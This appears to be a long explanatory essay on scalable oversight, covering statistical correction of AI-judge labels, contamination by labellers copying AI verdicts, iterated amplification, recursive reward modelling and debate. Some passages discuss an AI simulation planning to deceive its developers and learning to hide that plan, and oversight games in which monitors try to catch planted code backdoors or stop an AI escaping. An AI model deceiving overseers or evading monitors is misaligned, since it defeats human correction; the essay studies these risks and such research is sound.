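The human labels also have to be good, because the method treats them as the truth. That is reasonable for approval, where developers want to measure people's verdicts, but less so for factual accuracy. The raters in Bridgers and colleagues' fact-checking study were less accurate than the AI, so a correction based on their labels could make the AI's average worse.

### A worked example

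Suppose people would approve 60% of the chatbot's answers, the AI judge approves 70%, and the two disagree on 30%. These figures fix the whole table of verdicts:

| | Person approves | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| AI rejects | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The AI's verdict minus the person's is 1 on 20% of answers, −1 on 10%, and 0 on the rest. The average difference is 0.10, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 10% = 60%, apart from sampling error.

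The average of the squared differences is 0.30, so the variance of the differences is 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29. With 1,000 human labels, the standard error is √(0.29/1000), or about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.3 points. The AI-labelled set is so large that its sampling error adds almost nothing.

This judge is not worth using in plain PPI. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 60% with a margin of 3.0 points, because the human verdicts have a variance of only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With a better judge that approved 64% of answers and disagreed with people on 10%, the margin would be 1.9 points, and developers would need about 2,400 human labels to get that margin without the AI.

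A tuned version called PPI++ avoids the loss by giving the AI less weight:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. In this example the best value is 0.38, which reduces the margin to 2.8 points.

### What contamination does to the estimate

Now suppose 40% of the "human" labels are copies of the AI's verdict. Suppose also that copying doesn't depend on the item, so a labeller is equally likely to copy whether she would have agreed or disagreed with the AI.

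A copy never differs from the AI's verdict, so the average gap falls from 10 points to 6 and recorded disagreement falls from 30% to 18%. The estimate becomes 70% − 6% = 64%. The variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a margin of 2.6 points. Contamination therefore makes the estimate wrong and makes it look more precise.

The developers' 95% range is 61.4% to 66.6%, which excludes the true rate. If they repeated the exercise many times, their ranges would contain the true rate only about 15% of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make this worse, because 10,000 of them would still give 64%, but with a margin of 0.8 points.

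| Method, with 1,000 human labels | All labels authentic | 40% copies |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 3.0 | 64% ± 3.0 |
| PPI | 60% ± 3.3 | 64% ± 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 2.8 | 64% ± 2.4 |
| Weight on the AI in PPI++ (λ) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Human labels alone also give 64%, but their margin of error hardly changes. The false precision comes from combining them with the AI's verdicts, because the margin then depends on how closely the two match, and labels copied from the AI match perfectly. For the same reason, PPI++ gives the AI's verdicts more weight when copying has weakened the human check on them.

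Real copying is unlikely to be random. If labellers copied only where they would have agreed anyway, the estimate would stay at 60%. But if they checked the judge's rejections carefully and copied four in seven of its approvals, 40% of all labels would again be copies, and the estimate would be wrong. Wrong approvals would appear to make up 8.6% of all answers instead of 20%, while wrong rejections would still appear at their true rate of 10%. The judge would therefore look slightly too strict, and the corrected estimate would be 71.4%, further from the truth than the developers' original 70%.

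### How good the AI judge has to be

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) derives rules of thumb for PPI from simulations. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worthwhile, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software does not report a result with fewer than 15 human labels. The judge in the worked example has a squared correlation of 0.13, so developers should reject it. With 40% copies, its squared correlation would appear to be 0.36, above the lower cutoff.

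Developers can still need the correction when their judge is very good. Arawjo found that researchers often report high agreement between an AI judge and people, then run their statistics on the AI's raw scores. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial" agreement would have led researchers to publish a false result, even though they had combined several judges and had two people score a random subset. Agreement measures how often the judge errs, but a small error that always favours the same side can still change the result of a close comparison.

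How often current AI judges agree with people depends on the task. Shi and colleagues compared Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with committees of three unaided people on all their questions, which came from eight datasets. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so the two agreed on at most 71.8%. For Gemini, the limit was 72.6%. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so agreement should be higher on easier material. The questions also have reference answers, so agreement could be quite different on matters of preference, such as which of two chatbot replies is nicer.

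A judge's quality can also depend on whose answers it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined a shortcut in which developers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them to correct its scores for another model. The paper rated judges by Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge passes, plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

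Fiedler's test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 and 0.18. The gaps were smaller on mathematics, where Mistral Large scored 0.52 and 0.40 and Gemma 4 scored 0.67 and 0.64. When a biology comparison used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Developers who want to reuse human labels therefore need to know both who the judge was and which model's output they were judging.

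### Correcting the training signal

The same subtraction can enter training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, by Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), applies it to DPO, which trains a model directly on preference labels. DPO lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large for a pair of answers when the model doesn't favour the one that the label marks as preferred. If the labels come from a biased AI judge, the loss is biased too. The corrected version, debiased DPO, is

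corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human label)

where the second average covers a smaller set of pairs that have both labels. The weight w adjusts for the possibility that a different model wrote the answers in that set. It is larger for pairs that the model behind the AI-labelled answers would have been more likely to write, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both sets.

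Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. Part of that limit depends on the number of human labels, n, and grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree. If the AI disagrees with people half as often, developers need half as many human labels to keep that part of the limit the same.

If contamination replaces a random 40% of the human labels with copies of the AI's, the correction shrinks to 60% of its proper size. On average, the developers then train on a blend of 60% human preferences and 40% AI preferences, just as the 64% in the worked example is a blend of 60% and 70% in those proportions. Humans and the AI also appear to disagree less often than they do, so fewer human labels would seem to be enough.

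The experimental evidence is encouraging, but it comes from artificial setups. In their main tests, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a preference dataset to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They trained small models and measured how often an AI judge preferred each model's output to a reference text. In a further test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, served as the AI judge and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, stood in for the human, and the two agreed on 62.4% of pairs.

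| Task and source of the bad labels | Uncorrected DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction undid about 90% of the damage from bad labels when the errors were random flips, and about 60% when the labels came from the weaker model. The 60% figure is the better guide to practice because real judges make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers. But even in that test, no person gave any of the labels, and the model that stood in for the human also scored the results.

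A second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, so it doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. It beat its uncorrected version in every comparison. But on summaries, a different uncorrected method scored 73.1% against DIPO's 71.7%, so the choice of training method can matter as much as the correction.

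Neither correction is likely to remove the faint patterns that an AI judge may pass to a model from the same family. With a thousand human labels, developers can estimate an average only to within about three points, which is too imprecise to reliably detect or cancel a one-point bias towards larger numbers.

### Sending each item to the better judge

An average correction treats the AI judge as equally useful across all the data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case where this fails badly. The AI's predictions are positively correlated with the truth in one half of the data and negatively correlated in the other, so the overall correlation is zero and PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. If developers use only the predictions from the first half, the estimate becomes more precise, and it stays unbiased because they apply the same filter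 to the human-labelled sample and the large set.

Routing applies this idea to individual items, sending each one to whichever source is more likely to be right. It can help only if people and AI systems make different mistakes, and Shi and colleagues set out to measure how much those mistakes differ.

| Dataset | Subject | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Facts about different cultures | 1,227 |
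| Attune | Values and emotional intelligence in conversations | 800 |
| SafeAgent | Unsafe plans by AI agents | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Deception by AI systems | 464 |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning | 300 |
| FACTS | Factual accuracy | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | Bias and fairness | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Covert sabotage by AI agents | 106 |

Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of all items and Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would reach 78.0%. Pairing a model with a second AI is less useful than pairing it with people. Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. On the held-out items, perfect routing would reach 74.9% between the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% between either model and people.

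This potential gain depends on the human verdicts being authentic. If a random 40% of the committees' verdicts were copied from Sonnet, the share of items on which people could correct it would drop from 12.7% to 7.6%, and perfect routing would reach only 72.9%. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that people corrected the model's errors less often when they had AI help.

No perfect router exists, so they built several imperfect ones. One kind rescaled the two sources' confidence to make it comparable, then picked the answer with more. Another used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used both confidence scores to predict whether each source was right. The AI's confidence was either the confidence it stated or how far five sampled answers agreed. Varying the router, dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models gave 260 configurations.

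On average, routing scored 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources for every item. Even this figure overstates how well routing works, because for each configuration the researchers counted whichever routing rule did best on the test items. Routing improved accuracy in some configurations, but generally by far less than a perfect router would.

But confidence is a poor guide to which source is right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet, the correct one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for human committees, using the level of agreement among their members as confidence. Rescaling can make "80% sure" mean right 80% of the time, but it mostly leaves the answers in the same order, so rescaling doesn't help the router pick out the answers likely to be wrong. Shi and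 colleagues trained probes to predict from the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B whether its answer was correct, but found no method that consistently beat the better single source.

The mistakes that matter most for oversight may be the hardest to route to people. A router that relies on an AI's confidence won't send them the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. On the deception tasks, a router that used the question's content missed many of the same human corrections as one that used agreement among the AI's answers.

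It is also unclear how developers would train a router for work that nobody can check. Shi and colleagues could count who was right because every item had a reference answer. A sixty-page research review may not have one, and developers would have to assume that a router fitted to checkable items also works on such reviews.

### Doing without trusted labels

PPI and debiased training both need human labels that developers can treat as the truth. Egami and Shin offer a method for when no such labels exist. It needs at least three imperfect sources, which can be people or AI systems, and estimates each one's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them.

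A simplified case shows how this is possible. A labeller and two AI judges, X and Y, each say whether answers are acceptable. Suppose half the answers are acceptable, each source is as likely to err on acceptable answers as on unacceptable ones, and the sources' errors are independent. The labeller is right 75% of the time, X 80% and Y 90%, but the developers don't know this. They see only that the labeller agrees with X on 65% of answers and with Y on 70%, and that X and Y agree on 74%.

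We can give each source a score equal to twice its accuracy minus 1. If errors are independent, the product of any two sources' scores equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. Here the products are 0.30 and 0.40 for the two pairs that include the labeller, and 0.48 for X and Y. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.25, the square of the labeller's score. Her score is therefore 0.5 and her accuracy 75%, assuming she does better than chance. The same steps give the right figures for X and Y.

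Egami and Shin's full method lets each source have different error rates on good and bad answers. Three sources can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The method has seven unknowns (two error rates for each source and the share of answers that are truly good), so developers can solve for all of them.

The method depends on the sources' errors being independent. The older assumption was that, given the true answer, one source's mistake doesn't help predict another's, which is implausible if some texts are hard for everyone. Egami and Shin weaken this assumption by letting developers account for known factors, such as a text's length, language or difficulty, so that errors need only be independent among texts that are alike in those respects. They also suggest using unrelated families of models and putting related models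 in the same group. Errors within a group may depend on each other in any way, provided that there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of one another. Human labellers can form a useful group even if they are less accurate than the AI systems, because their mistakes may have different causes. But Egami and Shin specify that labellers must not see the other sources' verdicts.

Copying shows why. Let the labeller copy X on a random 40% of answers. Her recorded agreement with X rises from 65% to 79%, and her agreement with Y rises from 70% to 71.6%. The same calculation now gives:

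| Source | Actual accuracy | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller, including the copies | 77% | 86% |
| X | 80% | 90% |
| Y | 90% | 80% |

The labeller's copies of X's verdicts look like independent confirmation, so X appears to be the better judge. Accounting for length and difficulty doesn't remove this agreement, since it comes from her consulting X. With only three sources, the developers also have no spare agreement rates with which to test the assumption that the sources are independent. A fourth source would give them six agreement rates in total, enough for a test, although the test could still miss the problem. Developers who knew that she had consulted X could group her labels with X's, but that would leave Y as the only other group, and the method needs three.

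## Where do human judgements enter iterated amplification?

Developers can correct an AI judge only with human verdicts that are not copied from the AI's. In iterated amplification, a person reads AI helpers' answers to the parts of a question before answering the whole question. A model then learns to imitate the person and the helpers working together. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where people can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor reliably recognise it.

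### The training loop

Suppose a labeller must decide which of two sixty-page reviews of ibuprofen and warfarin a doctor should rely on. She could ask a model which review includes more of the relevant trials, which reproduces the bleeding figures more accurately, which uses the sounder statistical method, and which has conclusions that follow from its own numbers. She then weighs the four answers and picks a review.

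Training involves this person, a main model that answers questions, and a second model, the predictor, that learns to make the person's decisions. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The person answers some questions with the main model's help. She asks a subquestion, reads the model's answer, asks the next one, and gives her own answer after a fixed number of subquestions. The developers store the whole exchange.
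2. The predictor learns from these records which subquestion the person would ask next and what she would answer at the end.
3. The predictor takes the person's place. It splits fresh questions, puts the parts to the main model and combines the replies.
4. The main model learns to give the predictor's final answers directly, without splitting the question.

The main model starts out answering at random, so at first the person can answer only the questions she could answer without help. The model learns those answers and can then help her with slightly harder questions. It learns the answers to these too, and the cycle repeats.

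Choosing a subquestion is a decision rather than a verdict, but we can classify it in the same way:

| What the developers record | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The first subquestion | The person, before she has read any AI answer | Authentic |
| Answers to the subquestions | The main model | Derivative |
| Later subquestions and the person's final answer | The person, after reading the model's answers | Assisted |
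| Subquestions and final answers in the third process | The predictor | Derivative |
| Answers after training | The main model | Derivative |

The person's final answer is authentic if she weighs the model's answers about trials, figures, methods and conclusions, but derivative if one of her subquestions was "Which review is better?" and she repeats the model's answer.

The person's decisions train the predictor, which supplies the answers that the main model learns from, so the main model never trains on an answer that a person gave. Christiano and colleagues did this to save the person's time, because they expected a model to need far fewer examples to learn how she splits questions and combines answers than to learn to answer whole questions.

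"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" still treats the person as essential. Nothing outside the process measures whether an answer is good, so the way the person combines the answers to subquestions defines a good answer. In the paper's example of choosing between two designs for a transit system, somebody has to decide how to weigh the benefits and which risks are acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these value judgements from the person along with everything else.

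### A program in place of the person

No person took part in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. They chose five artificial tasks with known answers, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, and wrote a program that split each question by a fixed rule. In one task, the model had to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. The program split a question about 32 shuffles into two parts, first finding the item's position after 16 shuffles, then finding where an item in that position would be after 16 more.

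The researchers ran this program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. A model that learned directly from the correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took modestly more training steps than that model and about twice the computation per question, but it reached similar results without the correct answers.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to split questions with much less training than it needs to learn to solve them. But the researchers acknowledge that it isn't evidence that people can usefully split real questions. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a model's mistakes, since a program doesn't defer to a confident reply or get tired of checking.

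### One human decision in 85

Suppose the question about the two reviews splits into four smaller questions, each of those splits into four, and each of those splits into four again. The tree then has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 questions, including the original. The smallest questions, such as how many patients bled in one trial, need only a quick look.

Christiano and colleagues split each question only once per round, into four parts, rather than working through the whole tree of subquestions. The main model answers the four parts directly, using what it learned in earlier rounds.

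| Level | Nodes | Who answers when the person takes part | Who answers once the predictor replaces her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | The person | The predictor |
| Its four parts | 4 | The main model | The main model |
| Parts of those parts | 16 | Nobody in this round | Nobody in this round |
| Smallest questions | 64 | Nobody in this round | Nobody in this round |
| Live human decisions | | 1 of 85 | 0 of 85 |

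The 80 lower nodes still influence the final answer. In earlier rounds, the main model learned from the predictor's answers how to answer questions like the four parts, and those answers drew on answers to smaller questions. People's decisions also shaped the predictor throughout. But the label "human" on the final answer describes only the top node, and the label would be the same if 85 people had each answered one node.

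The label "AI" is no more informative once the predictor has replaced the person, because it would also apply to a chatbot that guessed which review was better without splitting the question. A useful record would include which version of the main model answered the parts, who or what combined the answers, and which human decisions trained the predictor.

### How an early error spreads

A person's decision can depend on earlier AI answers even if every label is correct. Suppose the main model learned early in training to treat "major bleeding" in a results table as "all bleeding". It therefore gives the labeller the answer that review A copied the figures more accurately, when B did. She combines the four answers sensibly and picks A. The record correctly shows that a person made this decision after reading answers from a particular version of the model.

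The predictor combines the same wrong answers in the same sensible way, so the main model learns that review A is better. Later, somebody asks whether pharmacies should change their warnings, and the model reports as part of its answer that review A is reliable. The misread table is now two levels down, where nobody will look at it. The error also affects what people ask, because a labeller has no reason to check how the trials defined bleeding if the figures look settled, and the predictor learns from her not to check either.

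The damage this does depends on how each node combines its parts. Suppose each of the 64 smallest answers is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and every step above them is perfect. If a node needs all four of its parts to be right, the top answer is guaranteed to be right only when all 64 smallest answers are, which happens 27% of the time. If any three correct parts out of four are enough, the top answer is almost never wrong.

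The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same model answers all the parts. If it misreads one table of a certain kind, it will probably misread others of that kind, and three wrong answers will then outvote the right one. Even models from different developers often err on the same questions, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini.

Early errors aren't always permanent, though. Amplification begins with a model that gets nearly everything wrong. In the experiments, as the model's answers to small questions improved, its answers to larger ones improved too, and accuracy fell only slightly from one level of difficulty to the next. But the program in those experiments could also look up basic facts, and it always got the correct value. Errors are harder to remove if nothing lower in the tree contradicts them, as when only the main model reads the results tables.

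If the developers later discover the misreading, they won't remove its effects by discarding all the AI data and keeping the human decisions. The labeller's choice of review A would stay in the dataset, correctly marked as human. It is still good evidence of how she combines four answers, so the developers can keep using it to train the predictor, but it is no longer evidence about which review is better. To separate these uses, they need to know which decisions relied on which AI answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, lists this kind of provenance tracking as a safeguard. It also warns that oversight suffers when the evidence reviewers use is not independent.

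### A trial with human labellers

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of amplification with people. They trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule cut each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. For each training label, the researchers picked one of these summarising tasks, and a labeller either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model. Except at the bottom level, the text to be summarised was made up of the model's own earlier summaries.

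The labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given. Their verdicts were their own, since no AI told them which summary was better, but above the bottom level they were judging how well one AI-written text condensed another. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A labeller comparing summaries one level up could not have spotted the mistake, and would have been right to prefer a summary that included the proposal.

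For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries on a seven-point scale. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, but on average they rated well below summaries written by people. The whole-book ratings were significantly lower than those for any single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, because the whole-book rating reflects the errors from every level.

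Collecting human labels higher in the tree didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the first section of each book, at the lowest two levels, did about as well as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. But further training on the original passages generally improved summaries one level up. This suggests that human judgements were most useful where people could see the book itself, although the researchers didn't measure the improvement systematically.

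### Does each step need a live person?

Defenders of amplification can reply that the number of live human decisions is the wrong measure, because the scheme only needs each step to be one that the person would endorse. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step as a person answering a question with access to a model, but notes that developers don't always need an actual person to carry it out. Christiano and colleagues hope for a final model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Such a team could never be assembled, so requiring live decisions would rule out the model they hope for.

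If the predictor does what the person would have done, replacing her loses little wherever her role is to supply evidence or to extend the designers' judgement. This is a good reply to the complaint that only one node in 85 is human. Developers can test the predictor by giving it and the person the same question, with the same answers to its sub-questions, and comparing their responses.

But "would endorse" is a demanding standard for a large tree. Working through all 85 nodes would take 169 decisions, five for each of the 21 nodes that split (four subquestions and an answer) and one for each of the 64 smallest questions. A predictor that matched the person on 99% of decisions, with its misses falling at random, would match her on all 169 only about 18% of the time. Many of the misses would be harmless, such as asking the same subquestions in a different order, so 18% isn't the chance of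 a correct answer. Still, a predictor can pass a strict test on single steps even though most of its trees contain a step that the person would not have taken.

The predictor's accuracy may also change during training. It learns from the person's reactions to the main model's answers, and those answers keep changing, so Christiano and colleagues update the predictor throughout. If the developers stopped consulting people after the first few rounds, the predictor would have to extrapolate to kinds of answers those people had never seen.

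A bigger problem is that people can endorse every step without endorsing the result. The labeller who picked review A would stand by her reasoning, given what the model told her, and the book labellers would stand by their choices. They would object only if they saw the misread table or the missing dance. So the defence also requires that the answers at the bottom be right, or that people have some way to find the wrong branch, such as a debate between two AIs.

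The main model learns to produce the final answer in one go, and the tree is only used to make training data. Christiano and colleagues say that the model may solve the task in a different way from the person, which they count as an advantage because splitting a problem is often inefficient. But a person who has endorsed every step in the training data hasn't endorsed how the model reaches its answers. Developers can compare its answers with the predictor's on questions like those in training, but they have to assume that the two would still match on questions too large for anyone to work through.

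### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea to collect verdicts instead of answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a procedure in which people train a first agent with ordinary feedback, use it to help them judge the work of a second, use the second to help them judge a third, and so on. If the latest agent writes fantasy novels, for instance, an earlier one might summarise the plot and check the grammar so that the user doesn't have to read the whole book.

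*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the first agent as learning from pure human feedback. From the second agent onwards, the person judges with the help of assistants. In the 2018 proposal, her share of the evaluation is expected to shrink with each round as she leaves more of the details to systems she trusts. Together, the assistants must also check everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the writing agent may learn to plagiarise.

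The proposal compares its case for safety to a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned and each agent helps produce an aligned successor. The comparison holds only if errors stay within bounds, and the proposal leaves open whether they grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

Some recent work uses the word "amplification" for training in which an AI replaces the person. *SAGE-32B* (2026) presents a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline whose teacher is another language model, DeepSeek. The teacher produces a dataset of five million examples by working through multi-step computer tasks. In a later stage, the smaller model learns from a teacher's critiques how to correct its failed attempts. The source label for these examples and critiques is "derivative".

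### Chains of AI overseers

Some plans involve people only at the beginning. In the comments on the forum post *how might we safely pass the buck to ai*, its author defended handing alignment research to AI systems that would build their own successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of such plans, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they would be justified in trusting. In his example, a funder runs an essay contest about its own mistakes, and the judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on their verdicts would have no obvious way to form better views than theirs. The verdicts all come from people, so labelling their source accurately would not help.

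The proposal starts with an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher doing three months of work. That AI would build a simulation of six months of the same researcher's work, which would build one of twelve months, and so on. Each step would be small enough for one simulation to check the next. Twelve doublings would take the chain from three months to about a thousand years.

Small errors might build up along the way. The author replied that faithful simulations would watch for them, and that a varied population of simulations, each likely to fail in a different way, could notice and repair one another's faults. This is the hopeful version of the tree, in which three right answers outvote a wrong one, and it too depends on the errors being different.

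Another commenter asked what developers should do if they caught an early simulation planning to deceive them. Training it not to deceive them might only teach it to hide the plan, and they mostly wouldn't know whether it had. The author suggested testing the retrained model with a second detection method not used in the training. The commenter agreed that some such methods exist, but thought researchers would constantly have to suspect that they were fooling themselves.

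A commenter also objected that many researchers working for three months can't always do what one researcher does in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. They added that safe parts don't always make a safe whole, and that Ought, a research organisation, had tried dividing work in roughly this way years earlier without success. The author conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best one and had served mainly to make the disagreement concrete.

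The author also accepted that the people at the start could not control the simulations at the end, which would be fully capable of doing something else, but claimed that trust could still pass from each simulation to the next. People would judge for themselves whether the first simulation was faithful, and each simulation would then check its successor. Every later assurance of safety would therefore depend on that first human judgement and on each simulation's ability to check the next.

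Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. Each model received one skill rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

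This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An overseer that is 400 points behind its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill in each role grows with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They used these lines to calculate the chance that a chain would succeed if its first overseer were rated 400 points below the final system, using the best number of links for each game. Every link has to succeed, so they multiplied together each link's chance of success.

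| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate is much higher than the rest, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates generally fall further as the gap in ability widens.

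Adding links helps when overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, and two links were best only over a middle range of gaps. Long chains also need very reliable links. If each of the twelve doublings in the forum proposal succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 28% of the time. For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each link would need to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

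These estimates come from simple games in which the researchers instructed models to be deceptive, and nobody ran a complete chain. Multiplying the chances also treats the links as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real links may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. If one rare cause makes all the links fail together, the chain succeeds more often than the multiplied estimate, because most of the time nothing fails. If each overseer inherits some of its predecessor's blind spots, later links are weaker than those in the games and the chain succeeds less often. All the overseers were language models, so the results don't show how well a person would do as the first link.

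## What does the human verdict contribute in a debate between AIs?

In amplification, a wrong answer low in the tree can go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look for it. Debate gives an AI a reason to look, because it can win by exposing its opponent's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in such a game, with a person deciding who won.

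### The rules of the game

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The AIs take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone deciding where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only these answers would pick it. But the first AI points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

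The judge hears only one line of argument. In a debate about whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, for example, the judge may never learn about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues think this one line is good evidence about the arguments the judge didn't hear, because each AI had an incentive to choose its best reply. This works only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as a claim to test by experiment.

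People would judge only a small part of what a debate-trained system does. Developers use debates to train it, and afterwards it can answer questions without an opponent or a judge. Irving and colleagues expected that human time might run short even during training, so they suggested training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Most verdicts would then be predictions of what a human judge would decide.

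### One step in 1,024

Suppose the labeller has to decide whether a review of ibuprofen and warfarin gives the right figure for serious bleeding. The AI that wrote the review, the defender, reached the figure in 1,024 steps. Each step reads one result from a trial's tables and adds it to the running totals. A second AI, the challenger, claims that the figure is wrong. The labeller doesn't have time to check every step, but Irving and colleagues describe a way to find the disputed one by halving:

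1. The defender states the running totals after step 512.
2. The challenger says which half contains a mistake. If the totals at step 512 are wrong, it picks the first half. If they are right but the final figure doesn't follow from them, it picks the second.
3. The defender states the totals in the middle of the disputed half, and the challenger picks again. They continue until one step is left.

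This takes ten rounds, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. If the defender added a trial's figure for all bleeding instead of major bleeding at step 700, the challenger first disputes steps 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and so on down to step 700. The labeller then sees the trial's table and the totals before and after that step. She notices that the defender used the wrong column and rules for the challenger.

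| Part of the result | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|
| Which of the 1,024 steps to examine | The challenger, using midpoints from the defender |
| The totals after step 699 | The defender, because the challenger did not dispute them |
| Whether step 700 is right | The labeller |
| That the review's figure is therefore wrong | The rules of the debate |

The labeller's verdict on step 700 is an assisted judgement, and it is authentic because she read the table and assessed the step herself. But the developers use it to record that the defender lost, and whether that result is right also depends on the challenger's choices. If the challenger had wrongly picked the first half, the debate might have ended at step 12, where the defender made no mistake. The labeller would have correctly approved that step, and the defender would have won even though its figure was wrong.

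As in amplification, a source label of "human" wouldn't distinguish the two cases unless it also recorded which step the labeller judged, which AI chose that step, and which claims she had to take for granted. She accepted the totals after step 699 only because the two AIs agreed on them. If both misunderstood how an earlier trial defined bleeding, the challenger wouldn't have known to object. Such a shared misunderstanding is a real risk when the debaters are copies of one model.

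In return, debate uses human judgement efficiently. If the labeller checked all 1,024 steps herself and was right on 99% of them, she would make about ten mistakes, whereas in the debate she has to be right only once. But the halving method needs each step to be deterministic, meaning the same totals and table always give the same result.

### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

The labeller's own errors matter more if the debaters can predict them. Suppose she errs at random on 5% of steps. Neither AI can exploit these errors, so if both otherwise play well, the debate gives the right result 95% of the time. A majority of three such labellers would be right 99.3% of the time if their errors were independent.

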